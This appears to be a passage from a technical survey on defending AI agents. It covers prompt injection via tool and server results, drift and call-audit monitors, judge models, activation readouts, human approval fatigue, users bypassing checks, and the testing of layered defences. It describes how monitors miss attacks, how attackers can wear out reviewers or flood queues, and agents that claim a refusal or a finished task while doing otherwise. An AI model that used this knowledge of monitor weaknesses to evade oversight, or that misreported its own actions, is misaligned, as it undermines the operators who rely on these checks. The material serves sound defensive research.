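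The SHIELD defence uses early calls to a server to learn what its results normally look like. It then flags results with missing fields, numbers far outside the earlier range or an unusual number of records. A language model can also judge whether a result is plausible. SHIELD cut attack success to 42.7%, so the agent still accepted many false answers.

SHIELD did best when the manipulation disturbed the form of the data. Attacks that removed privacy warnings from answers succeeded 43.1% of the time with SHIELD, down from 90.8%, and attacks that made figures drift gradually succeeded 40.5% of the time, down from 77.1%. Attacks that returned genuine data about the wrong company or repository still succeeded 74.0% of the time, down from 90.6%, because nothing in such an answer looks abnormal. Code repositories were the hardest setting, with attack success falling only from 70.0% to 64.7%, because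 their large, varied results give SHIELD a noisy baseline.

SHIELD wrongly flagged an average of 7.7% of harmless results, which Rostamzadeh and colleagues call low. If the errors were independent, a session with ten harmless calls would have a 55% chance of at least one false flag. A monitor with that error rate per call is better used to prompt a second check, such as repeating the query with another provider, than to block results.

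MCPShield's much higher detection rates don't mean it would do better here. It mainly checks for unauthorised actions, and a server that returns the wrong company's prices may not take any. One of its test suites includes a weather server that shifts temperatures, but the server's description includes the shift as a "system maintenance" policy, which makes the attack much easier to notice.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues attribute the high success rate to the trust that the server builds up with honest answers. They don't report a test in which the same false answers arrive on the first call, and they leave variation in the timing to future work. The agents may therefore accept whatever a tool returns, regardless of its record. Which explanation is right matters little for a monitor, but it affects whether telling an agent to be more sceptical of familiar tools would help. The benchmark also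 covers only tasks that read data, so it doesn't show what happens when an agent acts on a false answer by making a payment or changing code.

### Drift in the agent's behaviour

Drift monitoring can also track the agent's behavior. If planted text hijacks the agent halfway through a session, its pattern of calls might change enough to trigger a statistical detector. Shavit tested this idea alongside the intent-graph audit, which checks each call against a plan drawn from the user's request.

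AgentDojo tasks are too short to establish a pattern, so Shavit joined 20 to 30 of them into sessions of about 51 calls and created 12 artificial users with different mixtures of tasks. From the last 20 calls, the detectors measured how often the agent used each tool, how varied the arguments were and how the calls were spaced in time, and then calculated how far this pattern was from normal. One version learned what was normal from the current session and another from the same user's earlier sessions. Shavit also tried adding the audit's scores to these statistics.

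Detection rates differed widely across three kinds of attack. In a takeover, another person starts giving the agent tasks partway through the session. In gradual drift, that person's tasks replace the user's little by little. In a hijacking, planted text causes harmful calls within an otherwise normal session. The table shows the share of attack calls each detector catches when it wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Random guessing would also catch about 5%.

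| Detector | Takeover | Gradual drift | Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call audit | 5.3% | 5.0% | 76.2% |
| Behaviour in this session | 11.9% | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Behaviour compared with earlier sessions | 24.2% | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| Earlier sessions plus audit scores | 19.5% | 9.1% | 12.1% |

For hijackings, the behavioural detectors caught only 7% to 12% of the harmful calls, while the audit caught 76%. One likely reason is that a few bad calls barely change statistics taken over 20 calls, whereas the audit compares each call with what the user asked for. Adding the audit's scores to the detector that used earlier sessions raised the share it caught from 7.2% to 12.1%, but Shavit found that this mostly repeated what the audit had already established. There was no sign that the extra scores helped with the few harmful calls the audit had allowed.

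The order reverses for takeovers and gradual drift, where the behavioural detectors did better than the audit. The audit did no better than chance, because the new person's requests define new tasks and the calls fit those tasks. Even the best behavioural detector caught only about a quarter of the calls in a takeover, and adding the audit's scores made it worse.

The sessions are synthetic and the 12 users had overlapping habits, so richer data from real users might give better detection. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on call frequencies and timing to catch a hijacked agent when a check on each call is available. They don't refute MCPShield's periodic review, because Shavit's detectors monitor the agent and its user, not a third-party server, and MCPShield's review can draw on direct evidence such as a newly opened password file.

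## Working out the cost in time, tokens and human attention

Some checks cost money when the operator admits a tool, some cost time on every call, and some cost nothing until a call looks suspicious. To compare designs, an operator can convert them all into an average cost per call:

cost per call = A/N + c + e × x + R/K

- A is the one-off cost of admitting a tool or server, and N is the number of calls it then handles before it needs screening again.
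- c is the fixed cost that every call bears.
- e is the share of calls that go on to a more expensive check, and x is the cost of that check.
- R is the cost of one periodic review, and K is the number of calls between reviews.

The formula works for dollars, seconds of delay and minutes of a person's time, but each needs a separate calculation. Because of the first term, the probing that Zhou and colleagues propose suits servers the agent will use often.

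### What a judge model costs

The cost of running a judge model depends heavily on how much it reads. In *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) gave eight judge models the same 4,897 tool calls, which penetration-testing agents had proposed during tasks designed to elicit actions the user had not authorised. Five professional testers labelled every call, and by majority vote 7.7% were out of scope. The table shows two of the judges, at June 2026 prices.

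| Judge and what it reads | Cost per 1,000 calls | Violations caught | Calls flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, general policy only | $0.79 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2, policy and user's request | $1.38 | 78.8% | 15.1% | 40.3% |
| GLM-5.2, policy, request and earlier calls | $3.22 | 87.2% | 13.3% | 50.1% |
| GLM-5.2, whole transcript | $6.01 | 86.2% | 12.6% | 52.9% |
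| Claude Opus 4.8, policy and user's request | $4.20 | 94.2% | 18.8% | 38.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, whole transcript | $17.64 | 84.1% | 13.9% | 46.1% |

When GLM-5.2 judged calls using only a general policy, it caught no violations, because the limits of each task were in the user's request. Adding the request cost another $0.59 per 1,000 calls and made the judge useful. Further context helped much less. Opus 4.8 cost four times as much with the whole transcript as with the request alone, and it caught fewer violations, though it also raised fewer false alarms. Caldwell and colleagues ran each combination once, so small differences may not replicate. They also didn't test whether text planted in tool results could influence the judges that read them.

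A small judge that reads less can cost a tenth as much. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to judge each step of a coding agent's work, at $0.30 per 1,000 steps. Checking the steps against 847 text patterns first settled 74.2% of them without the judge and cut the cost to about $0.08. The saving hardly changed when they varied the share of runs that went wrong from 1% to 20%.

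The error rates weaken the case for staged checks. On 216 test runs, half of them harmful, the judge alone flagged 95.4% of the harmful runs and 5.6% of the clean ones, while the staged version flagged 75.9% and 44.4%. Only 40% of the staged version's detections came at the first harmful step or within the next three, compared with 89% for the judge. The judge therefore caught about 85% of harmful runs in time (95.4% × 89%), and the staged version about 30% (75.9% × 40%).

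The patterns could pass or flag a step without consulting the judge, so the judge never reviewed their confident mistakes. The 74.2% therefore measures how often the patterns were confident and is little evidence of how often they were right. An operator could also send the steps the patterns flag to the judge, but that would reduce the saving.

The judge's rates are uncertain. It flagged 36.4% of clean runs in a larger set built from the same templates as the development data. Felicia and colleagues consider the smaller set a fairer test, but operators should measure the rate on their own traffic before relying on either figure.

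### Reading the agent's internal state

An operator who runs an open-weight model can avoid most of the time and tokens that a judge uses. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) recorded the model's internal activity after it finished reasoning and before it wrote a tool call. They trained a linear formula to turn that activity into a score for whether the coming action was unauthorised. The training examples included the same action in a setting where it was allowed, so the formula couldn't succeed just by recognising risky kinds of action.

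Computing the readout's score takes 9 to 19 microseconds. A monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning took 33 seconds per call and processed about 4,000 tokens. This comparison somewhat overstates the readout's advantage, because the whole gate around it takes 32 to 97 milliseconds and 33 seconds is slow for a judge. *SAFETY SENTRY*, described below, needs under two seconds, but the readout is still much faster than either judge.

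Once the agent had written out its plan, though, monitors that read the text were about as accurate as the readout or slightly more so, and a gate based on the reasoning monitor prevented about as many violations. The readout also seems to detect whether the *agent* believes an action is unauthorised. On AgentDojo, where planted text pretended to come from the user, it raised no flags until Fayyazi and colleagues recalibrated it on 29 of the benchmark's tasks. It then cut attack success on other tasks from 11.7% to 5.7% with one model and from 28.5% to 17.5% with another. They didn't test agents trained to evade the readout, but they suggest using it to screen every action and sending only the flagged ones to a slower check, which seems sensible given these results.

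### One workload under three designs

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls a month to a local MCP server with five tools. The workload is invented, but most of the inputs are measured, on different systems:

- Admission takes 26 model calls, which is what MCPShield's default of four probes per tool requires.
- Every model call costs $0.00322, the price of GLM-5.2 when it reads the request and earlier calls.
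- A judgement takes 1.57 seconds. That is the time per step for *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a judge that can allow a call, refuse it or ask the user. The agent it monitored took 3.75 seconds per step.
- Fixed rules add 8.3 milliseconds per call, as in the AEGIS firewall.
- The staged check sends 25.8% of calls to the judge, as in StepShield.
- Tracing adds 2.9% to the agent's time, as in AgentSight. A model has to read 5% of the traces, which is a guess.
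- In the tracing design, a model also reviews the server's record every three calls, MCPShield's default. The reviews run in the background.

| Monthly cost | Judge on every call | Staged check | Rules with tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | $0.08 | $0.08 | $0.08 |
| Fixed model cost | $32.20 | – | – |
| Escalated calls | – | $8.31 | $1.61 |
| Periodic reviews | – | – | $10.73 |
| Total for model calls | $32.28 | $8.39 | $12.42 |
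| Added delay | 262 minutes | 69 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Delay as a share of the agent's own time | 42% | 11% | 5% |

The periodic reviews make tracing more expensive than the staged check, even though a model reads few of the traces. Reviewing every 30 calls would cut the tracing total to $2.76. But a server that turned malicious would make an average of 15.5 harmful calls before the next review, up from 2, if the sandbox let them through.

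The staged total depends just as much on the share of calls escalated. In OpenAI's snapshot of Auto-review, only 7.2% of actions went to the judge, and at that rate the staged check would cost $2.40. The judge and the trace catch different harms, so an operator who needs to catch both kinds has to pay for the trace as well as the judge.

All the amounts are small for 10,000 calls, and a cheaper judge would reduce them further. The delay is a bigger concern, but a faster model can help reduce it. Llama Guard 3, a small safety classifier, took 0.15 seconds per step on the same hardware as *SAFETY SENTRY*, but it only labels each step safe or unsafe, with no reason or question for the user.

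### Which delays a parallel check can hide

The table assumes that each call waits for its check to finish. If a call takes t seconds and its check takes v seconds, running them in sequence takes t + v seconds, while running them in parallel takes the longer of t and v. A two-second search with a 1.57-second check would take 3.57 seconds in sequence and 2 seconds in parallel.

A payment must wait until its check has finished, because a refusal can't stop it once the money has gone. *SPECMEM* (2026), which describes a way to speed up tool calls, therefore marks each tool as safe or unsafe to run early. A tool counts as safe if it only reads data, or if software can hold back or reverse its effects. The system can draft and check any call ahead of time, but it runs an unsafe one only after the check has finished.

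The operator, not the server, should set those marks and usually make web fetches wait too, since they can leak data. If a harmless read runs early, the software should keep the result from the agent until the check has passed.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* similarly recommends finishing checks on a user's request before starting the agent when starting it would be too costly or risky, and running both together when speed matters more. In OpenAI's agent-building kit, these checks run in parallel with the agent by default, so the model may already have used tokens or run tools by the time a check flags the request. A developer who relies on such a check to prevent side effects has to change that setting.

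Checks that change what the agent does next also limit how much delay can be hidden. CausalArmor, for example, has to clean suspicious text before the agent can choose again. Human approval can take hours. OpenAI's kit lets the developer save a paused run and resume it later, which frees the computer but doesn't reduce the reviewer's work.

### Why most blocks may be false

A false positive rate that sounds negligible can still produce more false blocks than real ones. In March, Anthropic measured a rate of 0.4% for Claude Code's auto mode, which means 40 false blocks in 10,000 harmless calls. How many real attacks it stops depends on how many there are. If p is the share of calls that are harmful, M the miss rate and F the false positive rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

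p(1 − M) / [p(1 − M) + (1 − p)F]

The table applies this to auto mode's 0.4% and its 17% miss rate on overeager actions.

| Harmful calls in 10,000 (assumed) | Harmful calls blocked | Harmless calls blocked | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8 | 40 | 17% |
| 50 | 42 | 40 | 51% |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |

Most blocks are correct only if at least one call in about 210 is harmful. Few operators will see a rate close to that in ordinary work.

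In ScopeJudge, where 7.7% of the calls were violations, half of GLM-5.2's flags were correct when it read the request and earlier calls. If one call in 1,000 were a violation, the same error rates would make only about one flag in 80 correct.

Forty false blocks matter little if the agent just retries once after each, as in Claude Code, but much more if a person has to review each one.

### What a person's attention costs

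Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, timed 80 volunteers as they approved or denied an agent's proposed actions. In one scenario, a user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only the final action gives the reviewer no reason to object.

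The study compared four versions of the prompt, with 20 people using each:

| What the reviewer saw | Median time | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 16.3 s | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Exact tool arguments | 23.4 s | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Arguments, user's instructions and full log | 38.6 s | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, organised around the action's effect | 33.2 s | 24.2% | 85.8% |

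Better evidence seems to have helped, but it doubled the time per decision. It is unclear whether the last version was better than the full log, since the estimated difference in unsafe approvals was compatible with no effect. Even in the best condition, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

If a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour (another assumption), a 33-second decision costs about $0.55, as much as 170 judge calls in the worked example. Reviewing 40 false blocks a month would take 22 minutes and cost $22, more than all the model calls in the staged design. At GLM-5.2's false positive rate in ScopeJudge, about 7%, the reviewer would have to check about 710 false alarms, which would take six and a half hours and cost almost $400.

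Cutting the number of approval prompts reduces the total time spent on them by a smaller proportion. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action spent 142 seconds in total. When a model handled the routine actions, the number of prompts fell from 18 to 10, but the total time fell only to 120 seconds. The time per prompt rose from about 8 seconds to 12, perhaps because the remaining decisions were harder.

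The model sent all seven excessive actions to the user, and people approved 46% of them. A third group, who wrote their own rules in advance, chose "ask me" for 81% of them and blocked the smallest share of excessive actions, about 40%. Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes, since one of the actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Still, the results suggest that people can make bad decisions even when a good filter selects which actions they review.

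### When people and auto mode faced the same commands

The largest direct comparison comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The published totals give the full breakdown:

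| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

By these counts, if an operator combined the two so that either could block a command, the pair would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone. If the person could overrule auto mode's blocks, and decided as these testers did, the pair would have stopped only 137. That number is probably too low, since real users might be more careful after seeing a warning from the judge, but it is still a good reason to require more than one click to override a block.

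The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, so testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others in some way, such as how fast they clicked.

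The study has other limits. Each tester saw one dangerous command, in an artificial project where they had nothing of their own at risk. The commands were obviously dangerous, and Anthropic reports no false positive rates for this test. Anthropic also ran the study on its own product and published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

Even so, these limits don't easily explain such a large gap. Half of the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe, and the volunteers, who knew that their job was to review requests, refused 45% of the unsafe ones with the plainest prompt. Anthropic's testers were busy with something else and had no reason to expect an attack, which is the usual position of someone supervising an agent. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice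 makes sense only if such reviews are rare enough for people to do them properly.

### Setting thresholds for a reviewer who tires

If people get worse with every prompt, sending them more calls can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this with a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first Q reviews and then deteriorates. After L reviews, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

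r(L) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, L − Q))

With a capacity of Q = 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. A guard model scores each action for risk and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. Setting the threshold too high lets dangerous actions run without review. Setting it too low wears the reviewer out on harmless ones. Turan tried every threshold on 125 actions, weighted towards hard cases:

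| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A *load-aware* threshold, which takes the reviewer's capacity into account, also makes it harder for an attacker to tire the reviewer with harmless requests before sending a malicious one. In the simulation, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack through 40% of the time after 50 harmless requests. With a guard that escalated 26%, the reviewer stayed fresh until the attacker had sent about 100. By 250 harmless requests, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time against either guard.

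Turan says that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and that nobody has fitted the curve to real reviewers. Anthropic's testers caught only 17% even early in a session, which suggests that it is far too generous to assume reviewers start out perfect. The safest shares in the table also reflect a test set in which two-thirds of the actions needed approval or blocking. The safest share would presumably be much lower in ordinary work, where nearly everything is harmless.

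If an operator applies this idea by raising the threshold automatically as the queue grows, an attacker could flood the queue until the malicious action no longer needs a review. It would be safer to make privileged actions wait for a rested reviewer and to limit how many requests one session can generate. OpenAI's documentation likewise advises developers of cybersecurity agents to refuse a call if its review times out.

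### When users switch the checks off

People who tire of prompts can also turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approval, in some cases because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

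This changes how an operator should compare two checks. If users switch a check off in a share s of sessions, and it misses a share m of harmful calls when it is on, it stops

(1 − s) × (1 − m)

of all harmful calls, provided that those calls are spread evenly across sessions. A strict check that catches 95% but is off in a quarter of sessions stops 71%. One that catches only 83% but annoys nobody enough to switch it off does better.

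Price, like annoyance, can lead people to avoid a security check. In August, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on its main Claude Code plans for the tokens that auto mode's judge uses, which removes one reason to avoid auto mode.

Uninformative prompts make the problem worse, because users gain little from reading prompts if they can't tell which ones are dangerous. In 31 of the 290 reports, the prompt showed the user a command but not what it would do to their files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

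*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent. Software that relaxes its rules after a run of approvals could therefore give the agent standing permission because a tired user kept clicking "approve".

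## Testing the layers together

An operator can't work out how well a whole defence performs from the error rates of its separate checks, because checks share mistakes and an agent may find another route after a refusal. The operator has to test the assembled system. A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. Define each harm as an effect that ordinary code can confirm, such as an email that went out or a file that changed.
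2. Run a sample of real, ordinary work through the defence. Count the interruptions and the tasks the agent still finishes.
3. Hold some attacks back from whoever writes the rules and sets the thresholds. Then let a separate tester adapt attacks to the finished defence.
4. Run a live agent with every layer on, with each layer off in turn, and with all of them off.
5. Make each check time out, crash or return an unreadable answer, and see whether the call runs.
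6. Repeat the tests whenever the model, a tool or a rule changes.

### Measuring effects instead of text

An agent can write a refusal and make the forbidden call anyway, or report a task as finished when it isn't. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores coding agents using programs that inspect files, databases, recorded actions and the logs of the server that would receive stolen data. Each of the 23 tasks contains planted attacks. One set of checks tests whether the agent did what the user asked, and another tests whether it did what the attacker wanted. The agent can't access either set.

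The definition of attack success can change whether a layer appears to work. If an attack succeeds at the first malicious call, exempting reads of the user's own data from Shavit's call audit appears to raise the success rate from 3.3% to 11.4%. The rate stays at 2.0% if success requires a call that can do harm. Shavit added the second measure only after seeing how the exemption affected the first, and reported both. An operator should choose the definition before the test, when nobody knows which one will give the better result.

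### Finding ordinary work to test on

Testing the layers on real traffic requires calls labelled as harmful or harmless. A user's approval is weak evidence that a call was harmless, since users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Having people review a random sample of calls, along with every call the defence blocked, gives better labels.

Invented tasks can make a defence look less disruptive than it is. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested checks for missing arguments, skipped steps and redundant calls. The checks recovered 19.9% of agents' failures with a false positive rate of 0.5%. But the benchmark leaves out tasks with several equally valid paths, because graders couldn't score them consistently. Everyday work includes many such tasks, and a check designed for one particular path is most likely to go wrong on them.

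Production logs can also provide evidence of harm. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% of the flagged sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. With auto mode, the figure was 2.4%. Auto mode may not explain the difference, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show the rate of harm across all sessions.

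### Keeping attacks away from the people who tune the defence

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran the OpenClaw agent on a real virtual machine with working test accounts for email and chat, and a small cryptocurrency wallet. Their 169 attacks had five goals, such as sending out private files or switching off the firewall. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the model and no added defence, 27.2% of the attacks succeeded. After Zhao and colleagues added a pattern filter on incoming text and a rule-based gate on tool calls, no attack succeeded.

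That zero is weaker evidence than it looks. The gate included seven rules written for this test environment, covering wallets, firewall settings, email and other attack targets. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the defence targets LivePI's attacks and don't claim it offers general protection. They didn't run it with one layer turned off, so the filter may have contributed nothing. An attack also counted as stopped if the gate sent the call to a person for review, but a real reviewer might have approved some of those calls. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often calls were sent for review.

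The defence interrupted 9 of 899 calls (1%) on 123 ordinary tasks. If each interruption fell in a different task, it affected 7% of tasks. The custom rules didn't cover many of the tools in those tasks, so an operator whose agent uses more sensitive tools should expect more interruptions.

Information about a test can also leak into a defence in less obvious ways. Shavit names three shortcuts to avoid:

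- using labels that mark the attacks to adjust the rules
- giving the model that writes the rules a list of tools taken from the recorded session
- tuning and testing on the same tasks

Apollo Research's two-week test of auto mode is a better example of withholding attacks for a retest. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had worked and kept a separate set.

The fall in the judge's miss rate from 12% to 7% combines the two sets, so some of the improvement could come from tuning. On the held-out set alone, the new version caught about half of the old one's misses and missed about 2% of its catches. If the old miss rate on that set was also 12%, the new rate would be

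0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% ≈ 7.8%

This is close to the combined 7%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. By the same calculation, the change would have caused more new misses than new catches if the old judge had missed fewer than about 4% of attacks.

Anthropic doesn't report how the change affected false positives, which matters because a judge can always catch more attacks by blocking more calls. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the exercise as a pilot, meant partly to work out how to test such monitors. The attacks were harsher than ordinary work, so an operator shouldn't expect the same 7% miss rate in daily use.

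### Switching off one layer at a time

Zhu and colleagues ran 2,500 trials with six coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They turned one security feature on or off while keeping the other settings fixed. Every agent used the same model, GLM-5.2. The percentages below are shares of individual checks, so one attack can count several times.

| Layer | Attacker's effects achieved: off → on | User's requirements met: off → on |
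|---|---|---|
| Judge model for permission requests | 95.6% → 29.2% | 95.4% → 77.1% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Limits on MCP tools | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Limits on file paths | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
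| Restrictions on untrusted projects | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
| Prompt-injection filter (one agent) | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

Each layer was tested on its own tasks and attacks, so the rows can't be used to rank the layers against each other. They do show that some layers added little. The injection filter reduced the attacker's successes from 16 to 14 out of 60 checks, a difference that could easily be chance. The filter looks for explicit injection phrases and adds warnings, but the planted text in these tasks resembled ordinary workflow steps.

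A layer's effect can vary widely between agents, so someone who read only the averages could install one that does nothing in their own product. Limits on file paths cut the attacker's success rate from 100% to zero in Codex CLI but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code. With the same judge model, the attacker achieved 81.7% of the intended effects in Codex CLI and none in Qwen Code, probably because the agents differ in which actions they ask permission for.

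A layer can also get a perfect security score by preventing all work. When Zhu and colleagues marked a project as untrusted, Gemini CLI would not start in any of the 40 trials, so no attack succeeded and no task was completed. In the other four agents with that feature, the attacker's success rate fell from 75.8% to 50.4%, and the agents still met every requirement.

The forbidden-command list *raised* the share of requirements met, partly because it blocked attacks that would have left secret keys in the user's report. But every task contained an attack, so this benchmark can't measure how often a layer disrupts tasks without one. The experiment with GLM-5.2 also doesn't test Claude Code or Codex with their makers' own models, which is how most people run them.

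Removing layers one at a time understates the value of layers that overlap. Suppose two layers each stop the same 90 of 100 attacks. Removing either one still leaves 90 stopped, so each looks useless, but removing both lets all 100 through. Testing each layer alone as well reveals the overlap. For four layers, that makes ten configurations: all on, all off, four with one layer missing, and four with one layer alone. Running 100 attacks five times in each configuration takes 5,000 runs.

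An operator should also check whether two layers fail on the same cases. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, people refused 14.6% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked (137 of 937) but only 5.2% of those it allowed (6 of 116), where human review was the only remaining protection. If their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of those 116.

### How much of a result comes from the model

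Anthropic also commissioned an evaluation from Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, using the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. The firm tested 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios that it had kept from Anthropic, running each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or the theft of private data. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

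| Agent | Attack success | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Latest Claude models, checks bypassed | 0.09% on average | 2 of 2,160, if these are the same three models |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Auto-review | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex full access | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

The headline comparison is between attack success rates of 0% with auto mode and 5.83% with Auto-review, Codex's judge for actions that leave the sandbox. However, all but about two attacks failed against the Claude models even without auto mode, so auto mode can account for at most 0.09 percentage points of the difference. Without either protection, the success rate was 18.9 points higher against GPT-5.6 Sol than against the Claude models. Nearly all of Claude's advantage in this test therefore comes from the model or from other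 differences between the two products.

Auto-review had more harmful calls to judge than the other company's judge did, and attacks succeeded 69% less often with it than with full access. Some of that reduction may come from Codex's sandbox, which full access probably also removes. The results don't show which company's judge is better, because the two judges faced such different numbers of harmful calls.

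Trajectory Labs gave both agents the same browser tools, which it built itself without the safeguards in OpenAI's and Anthropic's browser extensions. Anthropic advises treating the results as a measure of the underlying model, not of every safeguard in a real deployment. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models at high effort. Shortly before Anthropic published the results, OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review that could change them.

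Ten runs of one scenario are not independent tests, because an attack that fails once will often fail again. If every run of a scenario had the same result, zero successes in 72 scenarios would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of about 4%.

Nobody adapted the attacks to auto mode, either. Trajectory Labs had optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were unfamiliar to every model in the test. Adapting attacks to a defence can matter a great deal. AttriGuard's replays stopped every fixed attack in the main AgentDojo tests, but an automated attacker that could learn from the blocks still got some attacks through. According to Willison (2026), the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a working attack on auto mode in August 2026, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*.

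Elsewhere, the added checks seem to have helped. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 5, but that this holds only with auto mode on.

### When the agent ignores every attack

Shavit had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The live pilot ran GPT-5.2 with no defence on ten tasks, with two attacks on each. The planted text reached the agent in all 20 runs, but the agent never followed it. Shavit therefore didn't run the defended version, and the audit's security results still come only from replays of a 2024 agent that was much more susceptible to attack.

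Zero successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, so the pilot doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 is immune. But testers can no longer use the old attacks to show that the audit helps without running a far larger test. At the 0.09% rate that Trajectory Labs found for unprotected Claude models, they would need about 11,000 attempts to expect ten successes.

Replaying old logs avoids this problem but creates others. Shavit's replay treats a blocked agent as having given up, when a live agent might reach the attacker's goal another way, so it overstates security. It also counts every task with a blocked call as failed, so it understates utility. Counted this way, the audit's plain allowlist lowered the success rate on ordinary tasks by 7 percentage points, whereas AgentDojo's similar tool filter did not lower it in live runs. Replay is still useful for comparing rules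 on identical calls without rerunning the agent, as long as the final decision is based on live runs.

Live runs can also expose faults in the software around the model. In LivePI, all 15 attacks through group chats succeeded with all five models, largely because OpenClaw labelled messages from anyone in the group as coming from the user. A log recorded in another environment wouldn't have shown this fault.

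Another option is to test the defence without an agent, by giving it calls the task doesn't need. Sharma and colleagues do this with software that works through the benchmark's own solution to each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. At each step, the software presents the defence with other calls the agent could make, such as reading the wrong file or paying an attacker. This produced 10,471 tests, each labelled with whether the defence should allow or deny the call.

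Each unneeded call has a weight that depends on the harm it could do: 1 for a reversible read or draft, 3 for a reversible action that affects someone else, 9 for an irreversible action that affects only the user, and 27 for an irreversible one that affects other people or money. The score is

leakage = total weight of unneeded calls allowed / total weight of unneeded calls offered

Suppose the tests offer ten unneeded reads and two unneeded payments, for a total weight of 64. A defence that allows all the reads and neither payment scores 10/64, or 16%. If it also allows one payment, its score rises to 37/64, or 58%.

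The table adds two measures to the leakage figures given earlier. An attack counts as allowed if the defence would permit every call the attacker needs. The last column covers calls that a task may reasonably make but doesn't need, using the same 316 calls for all five defences. Claude Sonnet 5 made the decisions throughout.

| Defence | Leakage | Attacks allowed | Reasonable calls refused |
|---|---|---|---|
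| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 25 of 609 | 5.4% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 16 of 609 | 32.3% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 34 of 609 | 13.3% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 46 of 609 | 29.4% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 30.1% | 74 of 581 | 1.3% to 2.5% |

Auto mode left about three times as much unneeded access open as the others, close to the 35.5% left open by an ideal allowlist that names the right tools but doesn't limit their arguments. Auto mode also refused the fewest reasonable calls, which fits its narrow blocking policy. CaMeL's leakage was low partly because it refused nearly a third of the reasonable calls.

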